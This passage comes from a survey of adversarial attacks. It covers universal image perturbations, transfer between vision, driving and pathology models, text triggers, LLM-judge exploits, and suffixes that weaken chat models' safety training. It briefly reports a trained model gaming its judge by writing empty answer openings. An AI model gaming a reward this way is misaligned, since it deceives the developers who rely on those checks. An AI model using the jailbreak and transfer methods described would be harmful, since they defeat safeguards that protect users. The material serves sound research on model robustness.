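robust: E[ minimum over v of y · g(x + v) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose that for a feature g, y · g(x) averages 0.3, but an attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The attack brings the average down to −0.2, so the feature is useful on ordinary images but points to the wrong label on attacked ones. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using such a feature.

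To test the idea, the team gave each training image a random new label and added a small perturbation that made a standard network choose that label. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled. A new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class had its own fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments and reported 62.0% and 33.4%. The perturbations must have contained information about the real classes, since the network could not have learned the right answers from anything else in the images in the harder version.

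Some adversarial examples may have other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

Crawford and colleagues distinguish attacks that exploit features from those that exploit "bugs", or blind spots of one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether each perturbation also affected the copies. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks had little effect on the copies when changes were limited to 3 brightness steps, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8. In a separate test, they designed attacks not to affect the copies, and small random shifts, rotations and colour changes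 restored the original label about 86% of the time. The experiments covered only per-instance attacks, but such fragile blind spots seem an unlikely basis for universal perturbations, which have to work on thousands of different images and usually allow changes of about 10 steps.

### Universal perturbations as features

Networks learn much less from universal perturbations than from per-instance ones, which suggests that the two do not use the same hidden patterns. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiment with targeted perturbations on ten groups of ImageNet classes. A network trained on per-instance perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for one trained on universal perturbations. The lower figure is above the 10% expected from guessing, but below the 30%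 or more that a network can reach when most of its parameters keep their random starting values. Accuracy was still 19.1% in a control with fixed wrong labels, which suggests that some of the remaining signal is real.

Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.1% with two images to 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Having two images share one size budget does not seem to explain the drop, because when Park and colleagues halved the size of the per-instance perturbations, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than before.

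The network learned less from the universal perturbations, but people could make more sense of them. When magnified, they showed bird heads, cat faces and the outlines of cars, whereas per-instance perturbations looked like noise. When the team cut out random patches and tested each one separately, the patches that worked best also looked most like the target class. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when the team shifted them across the image, while per-instance ones fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. These results fit a suggestion in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that some of these patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

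A faint bird's head can affect the network's answer more than a clearly visible object does. Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). They passed the image, the perturbation and their sum through VGG-19 separately, recorded the network's scores for all 1,000 labels each time, and checked whether the image's or the perturbation's scores correlated more strongly with the sum's. They first tried the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

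When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the perturbed image followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the image alone. Zhang, Benz and colleagues conclude that the perturbation acts as the feature and the image as noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, though less strongly. With per-instance perturbations, which are made for a single image, the image still dominated the scores and the perturbation had little correlation with them, yet the network gave the wrong label. Such a perturbation seems to form the misleading pattern only in combination with its image. The main analysis used a single photograph, but a prediction based on the idea also held. If images act only as noise, an attacker shouldn't need pictures of the classes that the network was trained on. The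 team made targeted universal perturbations from unrelated pictures, and these worked about as well as those made with the original training images.

The low accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiment is compatible with this, because one strong cue for "bird" can override the rest of an image, but a network that learns only from such cues misses most of what distinguishes real birds from other things. The lack of variety in the cues is probably not the whole explanation, since using more distinct universal perturbations improved accuracy only marginally.

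The geometric and feature accounts also differ on how varied universal perturbations are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider them diverse, because any two are nearly perpendicular and a whole subspace of curved directions contains more. Park and colleagues doubt that comparing pixels is the right way to measure diversity, since perturbations for the same target looked alike and differed mainly in where the patterns appeared. For example, two perturbations that show the same bird's head in different corners can be nearly perpendicular. Their view seems more convincing for targeted perturbations, the only kind they studied.

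Two recent papers propose a different mechanism called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 label scores from only 512 numbers. Because the features overlap, activating one slightly activates others. Natural images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural images never do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and that perturbations look like noise because they activate many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. This explanation fits perturbations made for a single image better than universal ones, in which people can often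 recognise the target.

### What remains unexplained

None of these accounts fully explains why training produces such vulnerable networks. The closest results are proofs about two-layer networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that an idealised form of gradient training favours vulnerable networks even when robust ones exist for the same data. The proof covers only attacks on the training examples, and the number of examples must be limited. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, one perturbation works on many inputs and widening the network does not help. The attacker must still choose whether to add or subtract the perturbation for each input, as in the linear example. These proofs therefore don't explain how a single fixed v can fool a deep network on 90% of images.

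It is also unclear why certain labels become dominant. They may occupy large regions in the space of images, or have strong patterns associated with them. Both explanations are plausible, but neither predicts which labels will dominate in a particular network. Another open question is why a perturbation contains so much less information about the real classes once it has to work on more than one image. Park and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the images simply share the size budget. They suggest that the perturbation has to interact with different hidden patterns in each image, but they did not test this directly.

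## Whether one image or perturbation fools many models

A universal perturbation fools one network on many inputs because of how that network's decision boundaries are oriented. A second network has different parameters, which the attacker may never have seen. Whether the perturbation also fools the second network depends on how similarly the two networks' boundaries are oriented, which two linear classifiers are enough to show.

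Let the classifiers compute the scores w₁ · x and w₂ · x, where both weight vectors have length 1. As before, the sign of the score decides the label. An image x scores r on both, so it lies at distance r from both boundaries. Let c = w₁ · w₂, the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. The attacker has only the first classifier and pushes the image a distance t straight towards its boundary, so v = −t w₁. The scores become

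first classifier: w₁ · (x + v) = r − t

second classifier: w₂ · (x + v) = r − ct

The first label changes once t exceeds r. If c is positive, the second label changes once t exceeds r/c.

If the cosine c between the two classifiers' weight vectors is 1, the classifiers are identical and the same push fools both. If c = 0.5, the vectors are 60 degrees apart and the push must be twice as long to fool the second classifier. At c = 0.05 it must be 20 times as long, and at c = 0 no push in this direction reaches the second boundary. For images with 196,608 values, two weight vectors chosen at random would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/443, so an attack on one classifier would work no better on the other than random noise.

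An attacker can therefore improve transfer by using a source model more like the target, or a longer perturbation. The universal perturbations of 2017 had an ℓ2 norm of up to 2,000, about 44 times the smallest perturbation that fools a typical image. A perturbation that long, aimed straight at the first classifier's boundary, would fool a second linear classifier even at c = 0.023. Real boundaries curve, and their directions vary from image to image, so the formula is only a rough guide to deep networks.

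### Six networks in 2017

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their universal perturbations on all six of their networks. The table gives the fooling rates in percent for perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of ξ = 10.

| Perturbation made on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
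| VGG-F | 71.8 | 93.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

The perturbation made on VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53% of images, while the one made on GoogLeNet fooled the others on only 39% to 46%. Both fooled their own network on about 78% of images, so success on the source network doesn't predict how well a perturbation transfers. Transfer rates were highest between similar networks, at about 73% for VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in their number of layers, and 72% to 74% for CaffeNet and VGG-F, two shallower networks.

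Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. VGG-16's perturbation fooled VGG-F on 63.4% of images, but VGG-F's perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%. The cosine between two weight vectors is the same in both directions, so similarity alone cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that images lie closer to VGG-F's boundaries, which would make r smaller when VGG-F is the target. VGG-F was also the easiest network to fool with its own perturbation.

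These results are now mostly of historical interest. All six models are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and were built to classify ImageNet pictures. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and use attention to relate them to one another.

### Recent successes and a recent failure

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest recent results. It covers seven pathology foundation models, all vision transformers, which turn a microscope image of tissue into a list of features that other software can use, for example to detect cancer. For each model, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to sort images into nine tissue classes based on these features.

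The team then computed one fixed pattern using a single model, UNI2-h, and 900 images. They adjusted the pattern to make the features of each altered image as different as possible from those of the original, while changing no pixel value by more than 20 out of 255. The computation took about 13 minutes on one graphics card and didn't involve the classifiers.

On new images, the pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy to 12.3%, about what random guessing among nine classes would give. It also reduced the accuracy of all six models that the team had not used to make it. Virchow2 fell from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%. Random noise with the same size limit had almost no effect. On a separate collection of tumour images, the pattern lowered accuracy by roughly 20% across the models.

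Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned similar ways of representing tissue. The attack pattern may also exploit the way the models all cut images into patches, usually 14 pixels wide. The pattern often shows a visible grid, which the team links to this step. A test on convolutional networks could help separate the two explanations, but the team left that for future work.

Attacks can also transfer between different types of network. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with five ResNet-18 networks and four vision transformers. The attack used a generator, trained against one of the ResNets, that tailors a perturbation to each image, so the experiment tests whether one perturbed image fools many models.

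The source ResNet misclassified 2,336 of the 9,085 altered images. The other four ResNets also misclassified 82% to 91% of those 2,336, and the vision transformers misclassified 73% to 81%. These figures somewhat overstate the transfer, because the other ResNets misclassified 48% to 58% of all 9,085 images and the transformers 43% to 51%. Even if their errors had been unrelated to the source's, they would have shared about half of the source's errors. Some of the shared errors may also involve pictures that are hard for any network, since the other networks misclassified between 2% and 22% of the unaltered images.

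The attack lowered the source network's accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 39 to 56 points for the other ResNets and 25 to 40 points for the transformers. The source lost less accuracy because it had trained against this generator and learned to resist it. When the source and another ResNet both misclassified an image, they gave different wrong labels 37% to 48% of the time. For the source and a transformer, the figure was 54% to 57%. An attack meant to produce one particular wrong label is therefore likely to transfer less often than the drops in accuracy suggest.

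Two studies of self-driving systems reached opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that recommend a driving action in words based on a road scene. In a driving simulator, a car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian was crossing, and the attacker controlled a poster on a bus shelter. For each model, they searched for a poster that would make it output that the road was clear and recommend accelerating. The search used about 6,000 queries per poster and no gradients.

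The posters succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on the model they were made for, and 58% to 72% of the time on the other two. In a second scenario, a billboard was meant to make the car turn right into a barrier. It succeeded 74% to 86% of the time on the model it was made for, and 62% to 74% of the time on the others. These rates include any unsafe advice the models would have given without a poster. Each combination of poster and model had only five runs per scenario, so differences of a few points mean little.

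Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to shared vision encoders, the components that turn images into numbers for the language model. They class the encoders of Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based and treat OmniDrive's as different. But in both scenarios, the two highest success rates on a model the poster wasn't made for were between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. This is harder to see because the paper gives a relative transfer rate of 0.85 for LeapVAD's crosswalk poster on OmniDrive. Its own formula, the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source, gives 72.1/71.7, or about 1.0. The results show that the posters transfer, but they don't support the encoder explanation.

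Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, found much weaker transfer between driving planners, which take in camera images and choose a path for the car. They tested DiffusionDrive and three planners from the GTRS family, which score a fixed set of possible paths and pick the best. For each planner, they computed one universal perturbation and added it to every frame from a camera. They scored driving quality from 0 to 1, based on collisions, comfort, leaving the road and other factors.

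The perturbations lowered the average score of the planners they were made for by 28% to 76%, but they transferred only partly within the GTRS family. In the transfer test, a perturbation made on GTRS-DP reduced that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but reduced GTRS-Dense's only from 0.862 to 0.776. A perturbation made on GTRS-Dense reduced GTRS-DP's score from 0.875 to 0.808. The drops on GTRS-Dense and GTRS-DP after transfer were about 30% and 9% of those caused by perturbations made on each planner directly. The paper reports a 100% attack success rate for these transfers, but it counts any fall in the score as a success.

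Bouzidi and colleagues report "near-zero" transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, but give no scores. They point to several differences between the planners. DiffusionDrive uses a ResNet-34 network on images of 256 by 1,024 pixels, while the GTRS planners use a different network on images twice as wide and high. Resizing therefore changes the same perturbation differently for each network. The planners also generate and score paths differently. Because these differences occur together, the experiment cannot show which of them blocks the attack.

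The two driving studies disagree about whether using different designs protects vehicles. Fernandez and colleagues consider it weak protection, while Bouzidi and colleagues call it "a meaningful, if unintentional, barrier". The size of the changes may explain much of the disagreement. A poster can show any pattern, whereas the digital attacks on the planners could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps. In the linear example, a large enough change can fool even a model that has little in common with the source model. The posters were also optimised to work under small shifts and changes in brightness and contrast, which may have made them less dependent on the details of one model.

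### Attacking several models at once

The linear example also shows what an attacker gains and loses by averaging the loss over several source models. Suppose the attacker has N classifiers, every pair has the same cosine c, and the image lies at distance r from every boundary. The attacker pushes against the sum of the N weight vectors. The cosine between this direction and the direct route to a boundary is

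for each of the N source models: √( (1 + (N − 1)c) / N )

for an unseen model that also has cosine c with each source: c√N / √( 1 + (N − 1)c )

Dividing r by these cosines gives the length of push needed. For c = 0.5, the results are:

| Source models | Push needed to fool each source | Push needed to fool an unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 r | 2.00 r |
| 2 | 1.15 r | 1.73 r |
| 4 | 1.26 r | 1.58 r |
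| 10 | 1.35 r | 1.48 r |
| Very many | 1.41 r | 1.41 r |

Each weight vector has a shared part and an individual part. When the attacker adds the vectors, the shared parts reinforce one another, while the individual parts add up more slowly because they point in different directions. For a perturbation of fixed size, combining the vectors therefore makes the attack stronger on models outside the group but weaker on each source model, because less of the perturbation points towards that model's boundary.

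Adding source models helps more when the models have less in common. At c = 0.05, using ten source models instead of one reduces the push needed for an unseen model from 20 r to 7.6 r, but raises the push needed for each source from r to 2.6 r. Adding sources does not help if the unseen model has a cosine of zero with every source.

Wang and colleagues observed this trade-off in the pathology models. They switched the source model every eight steps, choosing from a fixed-size pool. With a larger pool, the attack affected models outside the pool more widely and evenly, but it had less effect on each model inside. The models in the pool still lost more accuracy than those outside.

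An attacker with only one source model can similarly give up some strength on that model to make the attack work better on others. The team's standard method hid random parts of the image and left out part of the attention computation while calculating gradients, so that the perturbation would not depend too heavily on UNI2-h's particular attention patterns. Without these measures, the attack was stronger on UNI2-h and weaker on the other models. Larger step sizes also kept improving the attack on UNI2-h, but transfer to the other models was best at a medium step size and then declined.

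Using more source models does not always improve transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. They made targeted universal perturbations using one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested them on the others. The number of source networks made no clear difference, and the perturbations worked almost as well on the unseen networks as on their sources. This fits the linear picture, because networks this similar leave little room for improvement. Allowing larger perturbations strengthened the attack on the source networks but did not improve transfer, which the linear picture does not predict. The test was narrow, since it used only 20 images from a single class.

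In the crosswalk scenario, Fernandez and colleagues also made one poster using all three driving models. It succeeded 64% of the time on Dolphins, 70% on OmniDrive and 64% on LeapVAD. The poster made on LeapVAD alone did slightly better, succeeding 65%, 72% and 72% of the time. The difference may be chance because there were so few runs, but the results don't suggest that the combined poster transferred better than the best single-model one.

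### Shared inputs and private representations

All of these attacks change the input. An attacker with full access to a model can instead change its representation, the list of numbers it computes partway through processing the input. Gupta and colleagues argue that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but that attacks on the representation transfer only if the models happen to arrange their representations in the same way.

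They begin with a network that turns an input into a representation φ(x) and computes the score w · φ(x). A second network can compute the same score from a rotated representation if it rotates its weights to match. For example, if the first network has φ(x) = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), its score is 3. The second network rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), and its score is also 3. The two scores agree on every input, so any change to the pixels changes both scores equally.

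Adding (−2, −2) to the representation lowers the first network's score from 3 to −1, which changes the label. In the second network, the two parts of the change cancel out and the score stays at 3, so the attack fails even though the two networks give the same answer to every input.

In general, the share of the effect that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated version. This cosine plays the same role as c in the earlier example, but for directions inside the networks. If the rotation is random and the representation has H numbers, the cosine averages zero and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 512, about 3.5% of the effect typically carries over, and half the time it moves the score opposite to the way the attacker wants. The probability that the cosine is above 0.2 or below −0.2 is less than one in 10,000.

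Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on their ten ResNet-18 networks. Perturbations added to the pixels transferred well, while those added to an internal layer worked on the networks they were made for but rarely transferred. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the networks' representations have not diverged much by that layer.

The team found a similar pattern when they attacked language models with soft prompts, strings of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into a model in place of words. A soft prompt that made one model answer harmful requests mostly had no effect on independently developed models with representations of the same size. Attacks made of ordinary text can transfer between language models, which fits the theory because text is an input they all share.

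The soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The team trained one version of Llama 3 further on three datasets, saving several copies during training. Soft prompts made on one of the resulting 13 models often worked equally well on the others. For the same text, the average cosine similarity between the representations of two of these models was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

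A second similarity measure, CKA, was less informative. It was above 0.99 for the related models but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This is consistent with the theory, because CKA stays the same when one model's representation is rotated, and a rotation is enough to stop a representation attack from transferring.

Gupta and colleagues developed the theory to explain puzzling results from 2024, when two research groups tried to make images that would jailbreak vision-language models (get them to comply with harmful requests). The images worked on the models used to make them but seemingly not on others. Even images made using eight models at once had little or no effect on new ones.

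Many of these systems combine a vision encoder with a language model, using a projector to convert the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues suggest that text is the real input to such a system, while an image acts more like a disturbance of its internal representation. In support, they found that no two of the models they compared had similar representations just after the projector. When they optimised the projector's output directly instead of an image, the attacks did transfer.

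This explanation is less convincing than the results on classifiers and soft prompts. The models also share pixels as an input, so by the paper's own definition an altered image is an attack on the input. Image attacks on vision-language models can also transfer, as did the roadside posters and the universal perturbations that Lu and colleagues made on open image encoders and tested on GPT-4o and Gemini.

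The attacker's goal may explain the difference. To make a photograph look like a cat, an attacker only has to mislead the vision encoder, and different encoders may represent cats in similar ways. A jailbreak has to change how the language model responds to a request, and the image can do that only through a projector that differs from model to model. The failed jailbreaks also involved Chameleon, a family of models that process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models represent images too differently from one another for a jailbreak to transfer, but they did not test this.

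### What predicts transfer

The evidence is clearest for shared architecture. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet's errors recurred more often in other ResNets than in vision transformers, and the 2017 perturbations transferred best between networks of similar design. But the gap on CIFAR-10 was modest, so an attacker has a good chance of success even without matching the target's architecture.

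The role of training data is harder to isolate, because the source and target models in these experiments usually learned from the same or similar images. Attacks transfer from ResNets to vision transformers, which suggests that the data matter, since these models have little else in common. This transfer also fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn the same faint but predictive patterns from the same images. A direct test would be to train networks of one design on different data and compare how well attacks transfer between them. The Llama experiment comes closest, but its models shared a starting point, which seems to have mattered more than the differences in their later training.

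A shared encoder helps, but it does not guarantee strong transfer. The GTRS planners use the same type of image network and the same image preparation, yet perturbations lost most of their effect when transferred between them. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the loss partly to each attack's objective. A perturbation made on GTRS-Dense is tuned to change the scores of particular paths, which has less effect on a planner that generates its paths differently.

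The attack's objective matters in other cases too. The pathology attack only had to change the features in any way from the original, and it transferred well to models with their own classifiers. Attacks that require a specific response, such as compliance with a harmful request, depend on more of the target model working like the source model. Models trained for similar purposes are more likely to meet that condition, but none of these experiments varied only the training objective.

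## Word sequences that work on many prompts and many language models

Like an image perturbation, a fixed word sequence can work on many inputs (universality), on many models (transfer), or both. Papers on language models often call both properties "universal", which explains part of the disagreement about how widely these attacks work.

### What counts as a small change

Language models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can brighten a pixel by one step out of 255, but any change to text adds, removes or replaces at least one whole token, which any reader can see. The bound ξ on pixel changes therefore has no direct counterpart for text.

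Researchers instead limit the number of added tokens, which is the simplest option, or the change in meaning. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) limits the change in meaning in attacks on an automatic fact-checker. Word sequences chosen only to fool the fact-checker lowered its F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, by 0.264. Sequences that also had to preserve the claim's meaning fooled it less. Some of the unrestricted attacks may have worked by changing what the claim said, in which case the new verdict was not a mistake.

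A third limit is on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model gave each next token a probability of about 1 in 50, on a geometric average. Strings of unrelated words have higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Finally, the attacker can be limited to adding fluent but irrelevant text, which a person would read and ignore. Success rates measured under different limits are hard to compare.

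### How gradients guide the choice of words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted universal perturbations to text. A trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that makes a model give a chosen answer when someone joins it to almost any input. If v ⊕ x is the trigger v followed by the text x, and y* is the answer the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the v that will

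minimise (1/N) · Σ J( v ⊕ xᵢ, y* )

over N sample texts. The loss J is low when the model gives the answer y*. Shafahi and colleagues did the reverse with images, raising the average loss for the correct label, because their attack was untargeted.

Trying every trigger is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of length five. But a model turns each token into an embedding before doing anything else with it, and the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding's numbers. The gradient gives an estimate of what a replacement would do:

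estimated change in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient, averaged over a batch of texts, is (2, −1). Replacing it with a token at (0, 1) should change the loss by (−1) × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −3. A token at (2, 1) should raise the loss by 1. The attacker can score the whole vocabulary this way, test the most promising candidates on real texts, and repeat the process for each position in the trigger. The tests are needed because the estimate treats the model as linear, and the new token's embedding is usually far from the old one's.

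Wallace and colleagues first attacked a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Three meaningless words in front of each review reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word reduced it to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that five tokens reduced the accuracy of DistilBERT, a later model, from 89.2% to 2.4%.

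The most extreme results came from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word to the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. When the added word was "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Accuracy on pairs that really were contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points.

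The triggers also transferred to other models on every task the team tried, but not equally well. The team found the SNLI words using two models and tested them on a third, whose accuracy on entailment pairs fell by 90 points, slightly more than the other two models' did. Transfer was weaker on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by picking a phrase from a paragraph. A trigger meant to make models answer "new york" to "where" questions worked 46.7% of the time on the model used to find it, but between 5.9% and 9.4% of the time on three others. Finding the trigger with two copies of the original model, trained from different random starting points, raised the rate on one of the three to 30.7% but slightly lowered it on another.

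The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 72% for "why" questions. That figure is for a shortened trigger, which the team found by querying the model under attack, so it does not measure pure transfer. The original trigger worked on 49.7% of the questions for that model and 31.6% for the model it was developed on.

The team also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator, with a six-token trigger meant to produce racist text. Of the samples from the small version used to find the trigger, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The rate was 58% for a version with three times as many parameters.

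### Shortcuts that many models learn from the same data

A word such as "nobody" works on SNLI because of how the dataset was made. Some words appear mostly in sentences with one particular label, and a model can use them to guess the label without comparing the two sentences. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word and label together) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) )

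Suppose a word occurs in 100 pairs and 90 of them are contradictions, while only a third of all pairs in the dataset are. Chance would give about 33, so the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. A PMI of zero would mean the word doesn't help predict the label.

The trigger words ranked near the top of this list for their target labels, and "nobody" came first. The team then chose words without the gradient search, taking those with the highest PMI for contradiction. Adding "no" to entailment pairs reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, and "tv" reduced it to 1.45%. An attacker could have found these words by counting, without access to any model.

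The same word works on most entailment pairs because the model relies on it more than on the rest of the sentence. It works on other models because they learned the same shortcut from the same dataset. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar explanation for images, but here the misleading feature is a word, so people can see it and check how often it occurs.

Wallace and colleagues had little success in turning other labels into entailment, which also fits this account. They suspect that models recognise entailment partly by how many words the two sentences share. A fixed trigger cannot increase that overlap for every pair, which may be why these attacks mostly failed.

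Word counts explain less of the SQuAD results. Triggers made from words that often appear near the right kind of answer did only slightly better than the planted answer alone. When the team cut every question down to its first word, such as "where?", the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The model was evidently selecting a phrase of the right type, and the trigger supplied one. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in one trigger raised its success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%.

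Shared shortcuts can also come from pretraining, the general training a language model receives before it is adapted to a task. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes triggers found on RoBERTa, a pretrained model, that worked after researchers adapted it to six tasks. The triggers also had some effect on BERT, a related model. Many looked like leftover text from web pages, such as button labels, and the paper traces them to uncleaned training text.

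### Irrelevant sentences and empty answers

Newer models are less easily misled by a stray word, but some fixed pieces of text still affect them when added to a prompt. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that cause models to make mistakes in mathematics. To save money, they searched on DeepSeek V3, then tested the sentences they found on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model from the same company that reasons at length before answering.

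The team first built a separate attack for each problem. Of 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, 574 altered versions fooled it, and 114 of those also appeared to fool R1. When the team checked the 114 by hand, only about 60% still meant the same as the original problem, and R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, a transfer rate of about 10% instead of the reported 20%.

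The team then picked three sentences that did not depend on the problem and added each one to 225 new problems. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and another was a question about whether the answer could be around 175. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, with a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. This increase is weak evidence that the sentences caused errors, because three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the sentences had no effect. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, and the one that left it unchanged was apparently the remark about cats.

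*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. It studies language models that judge whether an answer to a question matches a reference answer. Developers use these verdicts to train other models. In one training run, the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting as correct.

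Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty answers, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of these answers that each judge wrongly accepted.

| Judge | Average over all answers and question sets | Highest rate for one answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
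| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The empty answers are close to universal for Llama 3 70B, which accepted each of them on at least 31% of the questions in every set. The weakness is common among judges, but its severity varies widely from judge to judge and also depends on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on a mixed set of general questions but 28.2% on competition mathematics. GPT-o1 accepted only 0.4% on competition mathematics but 17.6% on school arithmetic.

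Training a model as a judge removes most of the problem. An existing version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on 160,000 graded answers accepted an average of 1.1% of the answers with no content, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version. Zhao and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.1% by adding to the training data 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong, none of them identical to the test answers. The judges seem to share this weakness because their general training gave them little practice at rejecting such answers.

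### The dispute over suffixes that weaken safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the trigger search to find suffixes, mostly nonsense, that made models comply when added to such requests. They reported that suffixes found on open models also worked on other models, including commercial ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) wrote that this result led to a belief that the suffixes transfer universally, and they tested that belief on 13 open models.

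Meade and colleagues measured how much adding a suffix increased the share of harmful answers. They made three suffixes with each of the source groups that had worked best in 2023, and found that the suffixes did not transfer consistently. Some models were affected, but the average increase was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. The team reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

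The resistant models' safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers, whereas models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to attack. The search often failed to find a working suffix for the resistant models. Suffixes made for Llama 2 13B, for example, raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. This is part of the reason that suffixes made for resistant models transfer poorly to other models.

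Universality across requests held up much better. In their last experiment, Meade and colleagues made each suffix using 25 harmful requests, then tried it on new requests from five collections, some on quite different subjects. On the models trained by imitation, suffixes that worked on the original requests generally worked on the new ones too. The 2023 claim was therefore largely right about prompts for models with weak safety training, though too broad about transfer across models.

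### What predicts whether a suffix carries over

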